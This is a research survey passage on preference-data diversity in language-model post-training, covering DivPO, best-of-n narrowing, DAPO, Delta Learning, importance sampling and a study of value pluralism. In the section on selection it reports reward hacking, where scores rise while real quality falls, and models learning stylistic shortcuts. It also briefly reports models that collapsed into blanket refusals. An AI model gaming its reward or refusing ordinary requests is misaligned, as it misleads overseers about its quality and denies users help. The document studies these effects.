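Suppose 100 answers about the job search score between 0 and 2, and ρ is 25%. The top pool contains answers that score at least 1.5, and the bottom pool contains answers that score 0.5 or less. Most answers in the top pool advise speaking up, but one that scores 1.6 advises waiting. Ordinary selection would choose the answer that scores 2 as the preferred answer, while DivPO chooses the one that advises waiting. If most answers in the bottom pool are hasty versions of "tell your manager now", DivPO chooses one of them as the rejected answer. The update then makes waiting more likely and speaking up less likely. With ρ at 0%, DivPO chooses the best and worst answers.

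DivPO can measure how rare an answer is by its probability under the model, by how often its words occur in the other answers, or by asking a language model. Probability worked best in a test where the model listed five words for a story. This measure may work less well for long answers, because their exact wording can be improbable even when the advice is common.

In another test, each model's word lists served as prompts for full stories. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote all the stories, 16 for each title:

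| Model that wrote the word lists | Distinct words in the stories | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 766 | 0.161 |
| Fine-tuned on the best of 100 | 704 | 0.163 |
| DPO on the best and worst of 100 | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 784 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

With a pool size of 20%, DivPO produced slightly more variety than the original model at almost the same score. Larger pools added more variety but lowered the score.

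The gains were larger when the model had to invent a persona with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Lanchantin and colleagues measured diversity as the number of distinct values divided by the number of answers in the correct format. When the model supplied fresh answers throughout training, this share averaged 8.5% across the three attributes after ordinary DPO and 54.1% after DivPO. The reward checked only the format, so all valid answers scored the same and DivPO paired them by rarity alone.

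DivPO's pairs therefore mix quality with rarity, so they aren't good evidence of what judges like. A reward model trained on them could learn to favour answers just because they are unusual. The pairs seem better suited to making a policy more varied before people compare its answers. DivPO also can't select a rare answer unless it appears in the sample. With 100 sampled answers per prompt, an answer that has a 1% chance of being generated each time appears at least once for about 63% of prompts, while one with a 0.01% chance appears for about 1%.

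### Does training only on the best answers narrow the model further?

In theory, best-of-n fine-tuning can narrow a model quickly. Suppose a model gives two kinds of advice equally often, and the reward model always scores "tell your manager now" slightly higher than "wait". The best of four answers is "wait" only if all four are, which happens 6% of the time. If the model learns these proportions exactly, a second round reduces "wait" to 0.0015% of answers. The size of the score gap doesn't matter because selection depends only on the ranking. In practice, the scores of the two kinds overlap, which slows the loss. If their scores have the same distribution, the expected split stays at 50/50.

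The story results fit this, as fine-tuning on the best of 100 reduced the number of distinct words by 8%. The persona results are less clear. Fine-tuning on valid answers lowered the share of distinct values from 24.1% to 17.4%, but the number of distinct values per attribute rose from about 1,100 to 1,700. The fine-tuned model gave more than twice as many valid answers, and the share tends to fall as answers accumulate and repeat earlier values. Among the persona results, only the drop after DPO on fresh answers is clearly a narrowing, because the number of distinct values fell to about 850 despite the extra valid answers.

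Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared RAFT, which trains only on correct answers, with algorithms that also learn from wrong ones, including GRPO. Models trained with RAFT improved faster at first, but their entropy fell quickly and models trained with GRPO eventually overtook them. The final difference was small. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, an improved version of RAFT averaged 56.1% on three maths tests and GRPO 56.3%. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the averages were 27.6% and 28.4%.

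*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found no extra narrowing from RAFT in ordinary dialogue, compared with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that learns from every sampled answer. With four samples per prompt, the two models had the same variety of words and word pairs. This is weak evidence about comparisons, however, because the models normally gave only their most probable answer to each test prompt. The figures therefore appear to describe variety across prompts rather than among several answers to the same one.

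Best-only training can also concentrate on easy prompts. With 16 samples each, a problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies about 14 correct answers, while one it solves 5% of the time supplies fewer than one on average. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) identifies this bias and argues against drawing the same number of samples for every prompt. Keeping at most five correct answers per prompt raised the score from 51.2 to 67.2 in *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to check code.

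Limiting easy prompts may not protect rare answers to a given prompt. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) addresses this more directly by proposing to discard correct answers that the model already gives often enough, so that training moves on to the rarer ones. Llama 2's developers instead brought back top answers from earlier versions of the model.

### Discarding groups with equal rewards

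Developers can drop prompts that yield no contrast instead of looking for one within every prompt. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this for maths problems with checkable answers. The policy writes 16 answers to each problem. If all are right or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and would produce no update, so DAPO discards the group and samples more problems until the batch is full.

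Adding this step raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 42% to 50%. The share of problems with only correct answers had kept rising during training, and some groups in early runs had contained nearly identical answers.

Rejection sampling needs more problems to fill a batch as the model becomes more consistent. At a success rate of 90%, 81% of groups of 16 answers contain both right and wrong answers. At 99%, only 15% do, so filling a batch of 512 groups takes about 3,400 problems. The researchers argue that this need not slow training, because the longest answers usually determine how long sampling takes. They reached the same accuracy sooner with the filter.

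Other results are less favourable to the filter. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that training went better without the filter. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that the filter concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, and instead draws more samples for hard problems so that rare correct answers have more chances to appear. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter but increases the credit for rare correct answers on hard problems. The filter remains common, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses it by default.

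Xiong and colleagues found that the main benefit comes from removing problems with only wrong answers. On these problems, a basic algorithm that gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 makes all of them less likely without giving the model a better answer to learn from. GRPO avoids this by subtracting the group's average reward, and the researchers credit this effect with most of its advantage over the basic algorithm. The basic algorithm matched GRPO when they filtered out groups whose answers were all right or all wrong.

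The filter does not make a narrowed model's answers more varied. With a reward model, developers would have to drop groups whose scores are close but not identical. Like Llama 3's filter for weak preferences, this could remove answers that differ in content but are equally good.

### When selection finds the reward model's mistakes

The highest-scoring answer is often one that the reward model has overrated, and the lowest-scoring one is often underrated. This matters more in a narrowed model because the real differences are smaller. Suppose the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the developer takes the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers:

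| | Varied model | Narrowed model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of real quality | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected gap in score | 3.95 | 1.80 |
| Expected gap in real quality | 3.16 | 0.07 |
| Share of the score gap that is real | 80% | 4% |

For the narrowed model, a score gap of 1.8 suggests that judges would prefer the higher-scoring answer 86% of the time, but the real gap implies only 52%. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because only 4% of the score gap is real however many are drawn. The example may be too pessimistic, since a reward model probably makes similar errors on similar answers. But a reward model that overvalues length or formatting can still give different scores to answers that offer the same advice and differ only in those features.

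*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a threshold number of samples beyond which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. A mild version of this may have appeared in the RSO experiments. When Liu and colleagues used a knockout tournament that favoured high-scoring answers, the trained model's win rate rose from 92.4% to 93.4% according to its own reward model, but barely changed according to a separate AI judge (71.9% to 71.7%).

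Training only on the highest-scoring answer is especially sensitive to reward errors because a single error can change which answer it keeps. When Ahmadian and colleagues added large random errors to the rewards, RAFT, which trains this way, lost much more performance than RLOO.

Some newer selection methods limit this kind of reward hacking. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, offer a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates it when success is measured by win rate. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses rejection sampling to treat uncertain rewards cautiously, and proves that the results do not get worse as the number of samples grows. It also shows that how well selection works depends on how well the original policy covers good answers, which a better selection rule cannot change.

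## Can other models' outputs and importance sampling fill the gap?

Other models can supply answers that a narrowed policy no longer produces, but judges then spend some of their time on answers the policy would hardly ever write. Importance sampling only reweights existing answers or comparisons, so it helps only if the rarer kinds of answer are already in the data.

### Earlier checkpoints and base models

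The easiest outside source to use is the reference model, which the developer already has. In the 80/20 example with β at 0.1, the policy gives the minority's advice in about one in a million answers, while the reference model gives it in half. A set of four answers from the reference model has a 94% chance of including that advice and takes no more compute to generate than four from the policy.

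If SFT has already narrowed the reference model's outputs, the developer has to go back to the base model, whose answers are worse. However, Karouzos and colleagues found that all their Olmo 3 models, including the base model, solved 94 to 97% of school maths problems at least once in 16 attempts. So the base model produces good answers, but someone has to pick them out from the worse ones.

Large differences in quality can also hide the difference a developer wants feedback on. If one answer about the job search is polished and the other rambles, most judges will choose the polished one whatever it advises. Having a finished model rewrite the base model's answers, as Samuel, Chang and Iyyer did, reduces this problem, but it requires an extra generation step and may remove some of the variety.

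### Asking for several answers in one prompt

The policy itself may still produce the missing answers if the prompt changes. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee. A request for one joke tends to produce the most typical joke, but a request for a list with probabilities produces more varied answers. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse without reducing safety or factual accuracy, and more capable models benefited more.

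The method is easy to try because it needs no training. But each answer depends on the earlier ones, so the answers are not independent samples, and the probabilities the model states may differ from how often it would actually give each answer. Prompting may also fail after heavy one-sided training. Dierking and colleagues found that their models could no longer argue from either of two values on request.

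Switching to another company's model does not guarantee variety either. Zhang, Yu and colleagues show that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all gave exactly the same joke about coffee.

### Delta Learning

Delta Learning deliberately creates a contrast by pairing a weak model's answer with an even weaker model's. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn from the difference even if its own answers are already better than both.

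The first experiment tested formatting. A small Llama 3.2 model wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three sections was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1. The model had learned to write more sections, and it went far beyond the two or three in its training pairs.

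In the main experiment, they trained the SFT version of Tülu 3, which has 8 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote all the preferred answers and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote all the rejected answers, so the pairs didn't need to be judged. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly higher than the 63.0 reached with Tülu 3's original preference data. Much larger models had written the answers for the original data, and GPT-4o had judged them at a cost of about $10,000. Generating the new answers took about 6% as much computation as generating the original ones.

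Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. A wider gap in quality helped up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, but not beyond that. Pairing the largest model with either of the next two largest did harm. Both answers in these pairs were much better than the trained model's own, and DPO made both less likely.

The developers of Olmo 3 used Delta Learning for the DPO stage of its Think model, with answers from Qwen models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this stage raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a programming test from 67.8 to 75.1 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 43.9% to 50.6%. Its score for following checkable instructions fell from 77.9 to 75.9. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) also reports gains from weak pairs in reasoning models, and attributes improvements on other kinds of task to wider quality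 gaps between the paired answers.

Delta Learning is better at restoring contrast between paired responses than coverage of the range of possible responses. Its labels record which response came from the larger model, so they don't show whether people would rather hear "wait" or "tell your manager now". It also did not restore diversity in Olmo 3, where both model lines that went through DPO lost some more diversity at that stage.

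### What a fixed pair of models gives away

If the same two models write every pair, any habit that differs between them helps to predict which answer counts as better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out by how much. If a feature such as a bulleted list appears in a share p₁ of the preferred model's answers and p₂ of the rejected model's, someone who looks only at that feature can identify the preferred answer with accuracy

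1/2 + 1/2 · |p₁ − p₂|

With shares of 70% and 30%, the accuracy is 70%, and collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce it. Opposite habits in two subjects can also cancel out on average but still reveal the label within each subject. If the preferred model uses lists in 90% of maths answers and 10% of coding answers, and the rejected model does the reverse, the presence or absence of a list identifies the preferred answer 90% of the time in both subjects.

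The researchers found such shortcuts in practice. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, the preferred answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset drawn from many models. For another pair of models, a classifier that saw only formatting perfectly separated preferred from rejected maths answers.

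They also trained an SFT version of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on both kinds of data. The dataset from many models, labeled by an AI judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Models trained on this single-pair data became much better at ranking the responses in their training data without a matching gain on benchmarks, as one would expect if they had learned the shortcuts.

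Curci and colleagues tested whether more variety would help without a judge by drawing answers from nine models, which they had ranked by benchmark scores. This improved the average result over single pairs for three of the four models they trained, but the gains were much smaller than those from the judged dataset. Variety may not explain all of the improvement, because the ranking used some of the same benchmarks as the final test.

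These results are hard to reconcile with the success of Geng and colleagues, who also used single pairs. Their proof that Delta Learning works for a simple classifier assumes that the two teachers' errors are mostly unrelated to the student's. Consistent habits of style may break that assumption for some models and not for others. Training settings can matter too. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that at first became less accurate when trained on Olmo 3's pairs. The problem was fixed by changing the training settings, mainly by switching off a mechanism that spreads work evenly across parts of the network. Training settings explain the OLMo 2 result less well, since the dataset from many models did work there.

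### Choosing among thirty models' answers

With many sources, a developer can generate more candidates than anyone could judge and then choose which pairs to label, which is called active selection. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 open models from 12 families answered every prompt. A reward model estimated each answer's quality and how uncertain that estimate was. A selection rule picked two answers, an AI judge labelled them, and the researchers updated the reward model before the next batch.

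Their two new rules select pairs of answers with a large gap in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. If one answer's score is 2 ± 1 and another's is 0 ± 0.5, that gap is 3 − (−0.5) = 3.5. DRTS draws a random score for each answer from its plausible range, then pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. The table compares these rules with four others, using about 60,000 prompts. Gains are in percentage points. The DPO gains are averaged over four benchmarks, and the reward model gains are from a single test.

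| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | Gain from DPO | Gain for a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Fixed pair of Qwen models | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random pairs. But reward models required about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the results of the full dataset without active selection.

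The fixed Qwen pair, which follows the Delta Learning recipe, did best for DPO but far worse than random pairs for training a reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the pair's lack of diversity. A reward model has to score answers from many sources, so shortcuts for telling two Qwen models apart help little. Even for DPO, most of the fixed pair's lead came from AlpacaEval, and it did much worse with two other training methods.

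*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues the opposite, that near-ties are the most informative pairs to label because their outcomes are the most ambiguous. The *ActiveUltraFeedback* results suggest that this does not hold in general. Two other selection rules in that study often paired two strong answers, and both did worse than random selection for DPO and for the reward model. A near-tie can still be valuable if the answers differ in content, but neither rule selected for such differences.

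Oh and colleagues had found almost no benefit from active selection when all the candidates came from the current policy. The two studies differ in other ways, but selection probably has more varied candidates to choose from when thirty models supply them. Selection reduces the number of labels needed, but generating thirty answers to every prompt still takes a lot of computation, and Melikidze and colleagues suggest choosing which models to query. An AI judge supplied all the labels, so the saving with human judges is unknown.

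### Are the policy's own answers better for training?

Researchers call pairs on-policy if the current policy wrote both answers and off-policy if other models did. Off-policy pairs can teach a reward model whether a rare kind of answer should become more common, but they are less helpful for correcting mistakes the policy makes now. If a base model's answer about the job search drifts into an unrelated story, learning that judges dislike this does little to improve a policy that never makes that mistake.

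*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compared off-policy and on-policy pairs on two models. Off-policy pairs did slightly better for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after SFT, and on-policy pairs did better for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had already been through preference training. The researchers think the Mistral model's own answers were too poor to be good examples. Each model did best with a mixture of its own answers and answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

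The mixture's advantage may be partly due to how it was tested. GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the candidates, scored all of them, and was also the judge on AlpacaEval. A model trained on such data could do well partly by learning that judge's preferences.

A further experiment tested the weighting on each answer in a pair separately. Giving more weight to pairs whose rejected answer resembled the policy's own writing produced most of the method's benefit. Doing the same for the preferred answer usually gave worse results than ordinary DPO. This makes sense, because discouraging an answer matters most if the policy would otherwise give it. Rejected answers from other sources can still help once the policy's own answers offer too little contrast, as they did in the anchored rejection experiments.

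### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling uses answers from one distribution, the sampler s, to estimate averages under another, the target t. Each answer y gets the weight

w(y) = t(y) / s(y)

Suppose the sampler gives answer A 99% of the time and answer B 1% of the time, and the developer wants to know what would happen if each appeared half the time. Importance sampling gives A a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, and B a weight of 0.5/0.01, or 50. In a typical sample of 100 answers, the 99 copies of A have a total weight of 50 and the single B also has a weight of 50, so each answer makes up half of the weighted sample.

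The price is reliability, because half of the estimate depends on one answer. If a judge misread it, that error counts fifty times. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which here is 100² / 2,525, or about 4. The 100 weighted answers are worth about as much as four drawn from the target itself.

B never appears in 37% of samples of 100, and no weight can recover it in those samples. All the weights are then equal, so the formula returns an effective sample size of 100 although half of the target is missing. The average weight is a better warning sign, because it should be close to 1 but is only 0.505.

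Comparisons make the problem worse because the weights of the two answers multiply. Only 2% of pairs have one A and one B, and each of those pairs gets a weight of about 25. By the same measure, the developer would need about 640 comparisons from this sampler to match one from the target.

Reweighting in the other direction, from a varied sampler to a narrow target, needs far fewer samples. If the sampler gives A and B equally often and the target is 99/1, the weights are 1.98 and 0.02, and 100 weighted answers are about as informative as 51 drawn directly from the target. This is a good reason to collect varied candidates first and adjust their proportions afterwards.

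### Why long answers have unstable weights

For a real answer, the weight is the product of the ratios of the target's probability to the sampler's for each token, so small differences accumulate. Suppose the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%, so that the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. For answers of L tokens, the effective sample size is then roughly e^(−0.01L) times the actual size. A hundred answers give an effective sample size of about 90 if they are 10 tokens long, 37 at 100 tokens and 5 at 300 tokens. For a comparison, L is the total number of tokens in both answers.

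Two models can therefore give the same advice equally often and still produce very different weights because they word it differently. Weighting by kind of advice would avoid this, but the developer would need a reliable way to sort answers by kind and an estimate of how often each model gives each kind.

### Weighted preference optimisation

Zhou and colleagues designed weighted preference optimisation (WPO) to make off-policy pairs behave more like on-policy ones. It multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by a weight for each answer, based on how probable the answer is under the current policy. To keep long answers from getting vanishingly small weights, WPO uses the average log-probability per token:

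w(y) = exp( (1/L) · Σ log π(token) )

With the average token probabilities from the AIPO experiments, a pair of the Mistral model's own answers would get a weight of about 0.58, roughly 12 times the weight of about 0.05 for an outside pair. The full method also adjusts for how spread out the policy's probabilities are at each token, because otherwise even the policy's own answers get low weights on prompts where many continuations are plausible.

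On existing off-policy pairs, WPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% for Mistral, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3. It did not fully close the gap with on-policy training.

WPO is counterproductive for a developer worried about coverage because it reduces the influence of answers the policy rarely gives, which are the ones outside sources were meant to supply. For example, if the policy has nearly stopped advising people to wait, a comparison that includes that advice may count for less.

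### Correcting the reward model

The same mismatch affects RLHF, because developers train the reward model on the SFT model's answers and then use it to score a policy that has moved away from them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, periodically retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving each pair the weight

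w = ( π(A) · π(B) ) / ( SFT(A) · SFT(B) )

Importance sampling gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to produce, without collecting new answers or labels. Unlike Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), it divides by the probability of the answers under the model that wrote them. WPO's weights would be a true correction only if that model had been equally likely to write any answer.

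The method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in all six main experiments. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers, according to a larger reward model that stood in for people:

| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | With two corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
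| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Reweighting may account for only a small part of the improvement. Each time Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model, they also made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, which lets the policy move further from where it started. In a separate test on the smallest model, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The remaining gain of about four points comes from single runs, and repeated runs of the main experiment varied by two to three points.

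The weights were also extremely mild, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them stable. A pair a million times as likely under the current policy as under the SFT model then counts at most about 1.4% more than a pair equally likely under both. Their proof that more data leads to the best available reward model applies to the full weights, which they used only in a small two-dimensional example. The error bound in that proof grows in proportion to the largest weight, so keeping the same guarantee with a largest weight of 50 requires about 2,500 times as much data as with a largest weight of 1.

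The correction, like WPO, targets the answers the policy gives now. A developer could instead target a more varied mix, with equal shares of "wait" and "tell your manager now". But the comparisons would still have to include both kinds of advice, and the developer would need to know how probable each answer was under the model that wrote it. These probabilities are easy to get for the developer's own base model and earlier checkpoints, but usually not for commercial models or text that people have edited.

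Reweighting can correct the proportions of answers in a dataset but cannot add answers that are missing from it. If no comparison includes the advice to wait, the retrained reward model can only extrapolate a score for that advice from comparisons of other answers.

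## Where people's values differ, does narrow output hide their preferences?

Narrow output can hide people's preferences because a comparison only records a choice between the answers on offer. Suppose a grieving user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time. If every candidate is secular, a judge who wanted a religious reply still has to pick one of them, and the data won't show that preference.

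Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) use this example to introduce the largest study of the problem, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They compared what people prefer with what models write, then tested whether training can recover a preference from different kinds of candidates. They provide strong evidence that ordinary candidates leave out common values, but less evidence that adding those values leads to models people like better.

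### What people chose and what models wrote

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or productivity advice, and picked one of four answers to each. One answer was Llama 3.3 70B's default response. The researchers chose the other three by hand so that two expressed opposing values and one was balanced.

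Most of the prompts used one of two value dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones, such as reason and openness to social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions. Choices scored 0 if they were traditional or survival, 0.5 if balanced, and 1 if secular-rational or self-expression. People's average scores varied widely within every country but hardly differed between countries, perhaps because the prompts weren't political.

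Zhang and colleagues then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer each response fell on. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people matched the models, meaning they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension.

The 41% figure is rough and probably makes the models look worse than they are. It excludes every case in which someone picked the default Llama answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four options. Including these cases moves people's scores towards self-expression, although many in each country remain on the survival side.

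Each score was also based on few choices. A typical participant saw about seven prompts per dimension, and removing the default choices would leave an American with about three. Someone who picked at random among the three hand-chosen answers would then score below the midpoint 37% of the time. Some of the apparent variety in people's values is therefore probably due to chance.

The coverage figures avoid both problems because they depend only on the models' answers. When a model wrote four independent answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values in 15% of cases and survival values in 30%, averaged over the models. Comparisons usually include at most four answers, so in most sets a judge with either of these values would find no answer that expressed them.

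Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 did not reliably widen the range of values. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, each time with "Of course!" and a question about what was on the user's mind. The wording varied, but none of the answers suggested getting back to work. Changing the language sometimes had more effect. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

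### Asking for different values

Zhang and colleagues address this with negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They prompt one model for four responses "that represent diverse values". As in verbalized sampling, the model writes all four together, so each can differ from those before it. When GPT-4o answered the procrastination prompt this way, one response offered a relaxed chat, another proposed talking through the task, and a third suggested working on it for just five minutes.

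Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the prompt named neither. Negative correlation can explain only part of this rise. Suppose each answer is as likely to be traditional as before, and the method only spreads the traditional answers over more sets. The gain is largest when that likelihood is 25%. Independent sampling then puts a traditional answer in 68% of sets, and perfect spreading puts one in every set, 1.46 times as many. Spreading alone could therefore have raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to at most 22%, so the request for diverse values must also have made traditional answers more common.

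The models could evidently still write such answers, since a simple prompt was enough. But the method relies on the model to identify diverse values, so it can miss some viewpoints.

### Can training recover the preference?

For the learning experiment, the researchers compared three sets of candidate responses to the same PRISM prompts on contested topics. Llama 3.3 70B wrote each response in the first set independently at a temperature of 1. The second set contained PRISM's original answers, which 21 older models had written independently. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the third set using negatively correlated sampling.

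A GPT-4o judge then played the part of a user with one of the four values and picked the candidate that best expressed it. The researchers used these choices to steer an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in four ways: ten examples in the prompt, SFT, SFT followed by DPO, and SFT followed by GRPO. The same judge compared each steered model with the original on 608 new prompts, so 50% means no overall change. The table gives the average win rate for the three fine-tuning methods and two models, with the range in brackets:

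| Value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% (49–53) | 51% (50–53) | 61% (55–70) |
| Traditional | 52% (49–62) | 56% (53–59) | 78% (70–83) |
| Self-expression | 56% (43–68) | 56% (50–63) | 80% (64–96) |
| Survival | 52% (47–58) | 62% (60–65) | 81% (74–88) |

Fine-tuning on independently sampled candidates mostly left the win rate near chance, while using negatively correlated candidates usually raised it to around 70–90%. Results for secular-rational values were lower, probably because the original models already leaned that way. The judge could declare a tie, and the standard errors reported for independent sampling are so small that most of those comparisons were probably ties, as would be expected if fine-tuning had barely changed the models.

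Putting examples in the prompt worked less well. Even with negatively correlated candidates, win rates were between 43% and 59% for three of the values, although they reached 77% and 86% for self-expression. In one case, steering the smaller model towards survival values, examples from the 21 models worked better.

One model could do better than 21 because most of the 21 favored the same answers. If every model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, a set of four answers has a 15% chance of containing at least one, whether the set comes from one model or four. Adding models helps only if some of them give the missing answer more often. This may have happened with survival values, where the 21 models did better than Llama alone.

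### How much depends on the AI judge?

The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels on 86% of test comparisons for the first dimension and 78% for the second. The same judge both chose the training answers and measured the results. This is reasonable here because the experiment tests whether training can recover the judge's preferences from a given set of candidates. It would be a serious flaw if the aim were to show that people liked the steered models. Human choices would be harder to learn from because people also care about length, tone and accuracy, and make random mistakes.

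Unequal KL penalties also weaken the GRPO comparison. Models trained on independently sampled candidates tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything. The researchers prevented this by giving those models a stronger KL penalty, which also kept them closer to the original model and so pulled their win rates towards 50%. Varied candidates still had an advantage where the penalties were equal. For the smaller model and traditional values, the win rate was 51% with Llama's independent answers and 83% with its negatively correlated ones. The DPO comparison avoids this problem because its β did not depend on the source of the candidates.

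Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two broad dimensions cannot represent all human values. This matters less for their negative result, since a dataset that misses broad differences will probably miss many finer ones. The success of negatively correlated sampling is harder to generalise, because the method may work well for religion and security but miss more specific disagreements.

### The role of earlier training

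The survey tested finished models, so it cannot show whether preference training made them narrow. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models from the base model through SFT and preference training. They asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Candidate responses can therefore be narrow before preference training begins, as in Olmo 3.

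Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with two popular datasets and concluded that it barely changed the models' values. Their conclusion is too strong for some topics, since SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. But the effects were generally small, possibly because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly took the same stance and differed in style.

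To test this, the researchers generated a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. DPO training on pairs where the supportive answer was preferred raised support for immigration by 53 points, compared with 2 points for training on one of the ordinary datasets. This is good evidence, from a separate group, that DPO needs candidates with different values to learn which values people prefer.

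The contrast in the new pairs did not increase support for immigration under every algorithm. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in early RLHF, produced no increase with them, although it had raised support by 11 points with the ordinary dataset. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this result mainly to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes.

### What later work found

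Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers. Annotators had to know some English, which probably excluded many people whose values differ from the participants'. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) addresses this separate problem of whose preferences to collect.

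*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared Community Alignment with six other datasets, using a small neural network trained to find features that regularly differ between paired answers. In PRISM, the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model refused. In Community Alignment, they differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. This supports the claim that the sampling method changes what a comparison can measure, though the check is not fully independent because the two studies share an author.

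Some of the added perspectives were unpopular. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. A model asked for diverse values may therefore give answers that few people want, although developers could have learned this only by showing those answers to judges.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used the Community Alignment dataset as a baseline for adapting a model to a country's culture. Training on the Indian comparisons brought the model moderately closer to India's cultural profile, but training on the Brazilian comparisons brought it no closer to Brazil's. This is a poor test of what the dataset was built for, because the profiles are national averages and Zhang and colleagues had found that people differed mainly within countries.

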